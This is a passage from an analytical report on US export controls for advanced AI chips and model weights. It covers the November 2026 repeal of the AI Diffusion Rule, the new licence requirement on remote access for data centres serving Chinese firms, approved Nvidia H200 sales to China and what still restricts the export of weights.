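BIS finally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 as part of a larger regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect the day it was published. The regulation's main purpose was to impose new controls on overseas data centers and on exports to five more countries. According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the regulation and directed BIS to issue it. It is strange for an agency to announce this about its own regulation, but it fits Hawkins's account of months of wrangling inside the administration.

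BIS wrote in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". This is hard to reconcile with its May guidance, in which it required licenses for Chinese subsidiaries under a paragraph whose text came from the AI Diffusion Rule. The two statements are consistent only if that requirement counts as a 2023 control that the 2025 rule restated.

The most detailed list of what BIS removed comes from an investment newsletter, in which Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, argues for buying Nvidia shares. Where it overlaps with BIS's summary and Morrison Foerster's analysis, the three agree. BIS removed:

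- the worldwide license requirement for top chips, which it replaced with requirements for particular destinations
- the country allocations and the list of partner countries
- License Exceptions AIA and LPP, which had little purpose without a worldwide requirement
- ECCN 4E091, along with the license requirement for weights and the definition of "model weights"
- the foreign direct product rule for weights
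- red flag 28, the warning to cloud companies about training controlled models for foreign customers

The repeal therefore also ended the link between the two controls. The certificate that barred AIA buyers from renting out chips to train controlled models ended with the exception. Any clause that survived elsewhere would have had no effect, because no models are controlled without ECCN 4E091.

It is less clear what happened to the validated end user program for data centers. Gayed writes in one place that BIS removed the program's caps, and in another that it removed the whole data center framework from section 748.15. The two differ because BIS had opened the program to data centers in October 2024, three months before the AI Diffusion Rule divided it into universal and national kinds. Part 748, which contains the program, is on the official list of parts that BIS amended, but neither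 BIS's summary of the new rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions validated end users for data centers. The universal kind is very unlikely to have survived in its old form, since only companies from the partner countries were eligible and BIS deleted the list of those countries. Gayed does not make clear whether an operator in the Gulf could still apply under the simpler 2024 version.

BIS kept two pieces of the AI Diffusion Rule, both of which Morrison Foerster considers significant. One is License Exception ACM, which lets factories receive controlled chips for assembly and testing. It became more useful on the day of the repeal, because BIS now required licenses for five countries, including Malaysia, where many such factories are.

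The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Before 2025, a chip made in Taiwan came under American rules only if it was going to certain countries or buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this to every destination, and BIS left the extension in place. The extension alone does not require a license, so a server of Taiwanese-made chips can go to Poland without one. But those chips remain subject to the EAR, so BIS can still require a license if a Polish data center later uses them for a restricted purpose.

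## What now governs exports of chips and model weights?

In December 2026, whether an exporter of top AI chips needs a license depends on the chips' destination, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, and which customers the data center will serve. There are no country allocations. BIS no longer has a control specific to model weights.

When BIS removed the worldwide license requirement in November, it restored the earlier one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. Chips for Vietnam or Saudi Arabia therefore still need a license, as do chips for any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed destination, wherever it takes delivery. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ownership, since a delivery address reveals little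 about who owns the buyer. India and Poland, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited to 50,000 H100s each, can now import any number without a license, unless the exporter knows of a restricted buyer or use.

### Renting out more than 12 million TPP

BIS did not reverse its old position that renting out computing power is not an export, and Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the change as a material narrowing. BIS controls the chips according to what the data center will do with them. Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed destinations:

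12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is about 333 chips for Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far below what frontier training requires. Those H100s could run about 3,700 copies of a model with 200 billion active parameters. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, so the control covers remote inference, which the AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict.

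Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter therefore cannot escape the requirement by not asking a data center who its customers are.

The control also applies after the sale, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license from BIS. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. BIS also ruled out the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

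BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several of them. BIS also appears to combine the computing power used by all customers from arms-embargoed destinations, in which case ten Chinese startups renting 80 H100s each would put a data center over the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest.

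Renting from several unconnected operators makes the threshold easier to avoid. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, which needs fast connections between chips, but it could run separate copies of a finished model at each site, for a total of about 35,000 copies. The control is therefore likely to hinder training more than inference.

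Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue to serve them without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews the applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on purchases. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary wants to buy the chips, BIS presumes it should refuse.

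BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shopper or videos for a TikTok user, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can also train a language model, and an operator who rents out whole servers may have no easy way to tell which a customer is doing.

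The rule covers only overseas data centers. A Chinese company that can no longer rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could apparently still rent them in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States have not been exported. A broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

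### What Chinese companies were renting

Several Chinese companies rented advanced chips abroad openly enough for journalists to find out.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. If each server had eight H100s, the company was using 38 million TPP, three times the new threshold. The engineers planned to take the finished model home. The AI Diffusion Rule would probably not have controlled its weights, since 2,400 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations.

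In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a data center in Jakarta, roughly seven times the threshold. That month the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asia. Renting the chips was generally legal at the time, so the companies had little reason to hide it, which makes these reports more believable than most estimates of smuggling. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rented in total.

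The case that got the most attention before the rule came out involved suspected smuggling rather than rentals. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at a reported $12 billion and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 each, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, eight times the allocation the AI Diffusion Rule gave Singapore. BIS had already prohibited smuggling, and the new license requirement for Singapore addresses it more directly than the control on rentals does.

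### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a license to send top chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser.

Exporters don't need a license to ship chips to a company headquartered in the United States, or to its subsidiary, as long as they report the shipments. Stan writes that the reports are monthly. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company with a million H100s could have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia. It can now put any number there, but it still needs a license if the data center supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

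Local buyers in these countries have lost more. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Brazilian university could have bought 500 H100s without a license. It now needs a license to buy even one, while a university in Warsaw does not. A Malaysian data center operator has to wait for BIS to approve each purchase, while the American companies it competes with do not. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in Southeast Asia, where many of the largest new data centers are going up.

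The choice of countries also affects chip designers. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data center chip, and it left factories fewer ways to overcome that presumption for designers in places that need a license, which now include Singapore and Malaysia. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to use a front company in Singapore to have its chips made in Taiwan.

### The Gulf agreements and the exports program

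The Trump administration replaced the AI Diffusion Rule's allocations with separate negotiations, most importantly in the Gulf. According to the White House, the United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to align its national security regulations with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule had also wanted to keep most of the largest data centers in America.

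Saudi Arabia signed a partnership on AI with the United States in November 2025. Commerce then authorized exports to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". By the TPP measure, that is about 2.1 billion per company:

2.1 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 2.7 country allocations

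One company in each country could therefore buy more than the country's doubled allocation, and about a third more than a national validated end user could have installed at the time. Commerce has published few details of the security requirements, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's standard was public, so other operators knew how to qualify. Negotiating terms individually lets the government require more of a risky buyer, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

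For most other countries, the administration relies on export promotion. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose packages of chips, networking, models, security measures and applications for foreign customers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Companies must still follow export controls, so a package for Indonesia may need a license. Promoting model exports is a sharp change from January 2025, when BIS's default was to refuse most requests to send the best closed models to companies in capped countries.

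### Nvidia's sales to China

In 2026 the United States approved large sales of AI chips to China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its licensing policy on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200's TPP is far too high.

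BIS attached conditions to these sales:

- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may be no more than half of those to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States.
- The buyer must have adequate physical security, screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.
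- The application must list remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The maximum is a share of American sales, so it rises when Nvidia sells more H200s in the United States. The laboratory test also has a financial purpose. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States for testing, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that they would presumably incur a 25 percent import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chips are imported.

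BIS then approved sales quickly. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The committee's chairman released the license application records on 19 November 2026, the day the AI Diffusion Rule was removed from the regulations. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals took six months. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would total 13.9 billion TPP, or nearly 18 country allocations.

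The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to sell through what it calls "possible chip-smuggling fronts". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

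Far fewer chips reached mainland China, because the Chinese government held them back to reduce dependence on American technology. The first deliveries came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each Chinese company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American license but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. BIS considers sales case by case only if the user is in China or Macau. Hong Kong meets both requirements, because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

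AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the estimate is too high.

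On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The American policy remains in force, so the main limit on legal sales in late 2026 came from Beijing.

### What still restricts the export of weights?

Sending a closed model's weights abroad now requires a license only if the recipient or its plans trigger one. No entry on the control list has named weights since BIS deleted ECCN 4E091. Unpublished weights from an American developer are still technology under the EAR, but they most likely fall under EAR99, the residual class for items the list does not describe, which companies can send to most of the world without a license.

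A developer would still need a license to send weights to Cuba, Iran or North Korea, or to a company on BIS's Entity List. It would also need one if it knew that the recipient would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. These controls are older than the AI Diffusion Rule and apply to ordinary goods as well. They do not depend on a model's capabilities or training compute.

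Model weights are now, oddly, easier to export than chips. A California developer could send its newest model to a software company in Shanghai without a license if the company was not on the Entity List and the developer knew of no prohibited use. Selling the same company one H200 would require a license, a laboratory test and probably a 25 percent tariff. Renting it 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would also require a license. The foreign direct product rule for weights is gone too, so a French company that trains a model on American-designed chips no longer needs BIS permission to give the model to a Brazilian bank.

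Other policies add little legal restraint. The framework for government review of frontier models, which began in 2026, is voluntary, so it cannot stop a developer from exporting one. The Remote Access Security Act is about access to hardware. The ENFORCE Act of 2024 would have given Commerce clear authority to control exports of AI systems, but Congress never passed it. Even without that law, BIS used its existing powers to create ECCN 4E091 in 2025, and it could presumably do so again.

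Developers have their own reasons not to hand over their best models, since a company that gives away a copy of the weights may lose control of a product that was expensive to train. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to sell its services to companies more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it doesn't serve, wherever those companies operate. But Anthropic can change this policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind anyone else.

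Some developers let customers run closed models on their own servers. Google has offered a version of Gemini this way since 2025, for use on servers in customers' own buildings, and its early users included government agencies in Singapore. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, such an arrangement would have faced a presumption of denial if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Today the servers may need a license because they contain controlled chips, but the model does not need one. No general export rule requires the customer to guard the weights, although BIS can attach conditions to the license for the chips.

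### The old and new controls compared

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Controls in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is limited | Buyers in or from more than 100 capped countries; near-ban for arms-embargoed destinations | Buyers in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and five more countries; companies headquartered in arms-embargoed destinations, anywhere |
| How much | 790 million TPP per capped country for three years, plus separate limits for validated end users | No country caps; sales of H200-class chips to China limited to half of US sales |
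| Remote training | AIA buyers and validated end users could not rent out chips to train controlled models for customers from outside the partner countries | License to supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from arms-embargoed destinations |
| Remote inference | Allowed | Same license as for training; recommender systems exempt |
| Weights | License for closed models above 10^26 operations, with an exception for partner-country companies | No specific control; general rules on embargoes, listed companies and dangerous uses |
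| Security conditions | Published standard for validated end users and for controlled weights stored abroad | Terms of individual licenses and agreements |

The new rule is stricter on remote access by Chinese companies and much looser for most of the world. Under the Diffusion Rule, an Indian company would have needed BIS's permission to rent chips from an AIA buyer to train a model above 10^26 operations. It can now rent as many chips as it can pay for, train the model and move the weights to India.

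### Can BIS enforce the new rule?

Early reactions in Congress were favorable. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, calling the rule "an important step" in keeping chips out of the wrong hands. Lawyers who advise data center companies have been more cautious. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key subjects of public comments, due by 19 January 2027. It also objects that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Operators who relied on BIS's old opinions about cloud computing may now worry about contracts they thought were lawful.

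The control depends on operators knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore, which can use a reseller. BIS expects data centers to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, but a small operator may lack the skill to trace a chain of shell companies and has a financial reason not to look very hard. BIS would also need to find out what happens inside hundreds of foreign data centers with an enforcement staff that even supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule considered too small. In one respect, rentals are easier to investigate than smuggled chips, because the data center stays in place and keeps bills and usage records.

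BIS's main threat against an operator is again to cut off future chips, which may not deter one that already has enough chips and a profitable Chinese customer. BIS says governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The AI Diffusion Rule had offered cooperative governments a larger chip allocation, whereas BIS now relies mostly on threats against uncooperative ones.

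The rule may also cause trouble because officials outside BIS drafted it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff will have to answer companies' questions about the rule's thresholds and its provisions on linked data centers.

The first test will be the February deadline, by which operators with large Chinese customers must apply for a license, drop those customers or risk serving them without one. BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, so the public may learn how many operators applied only if Congress releases the records again.
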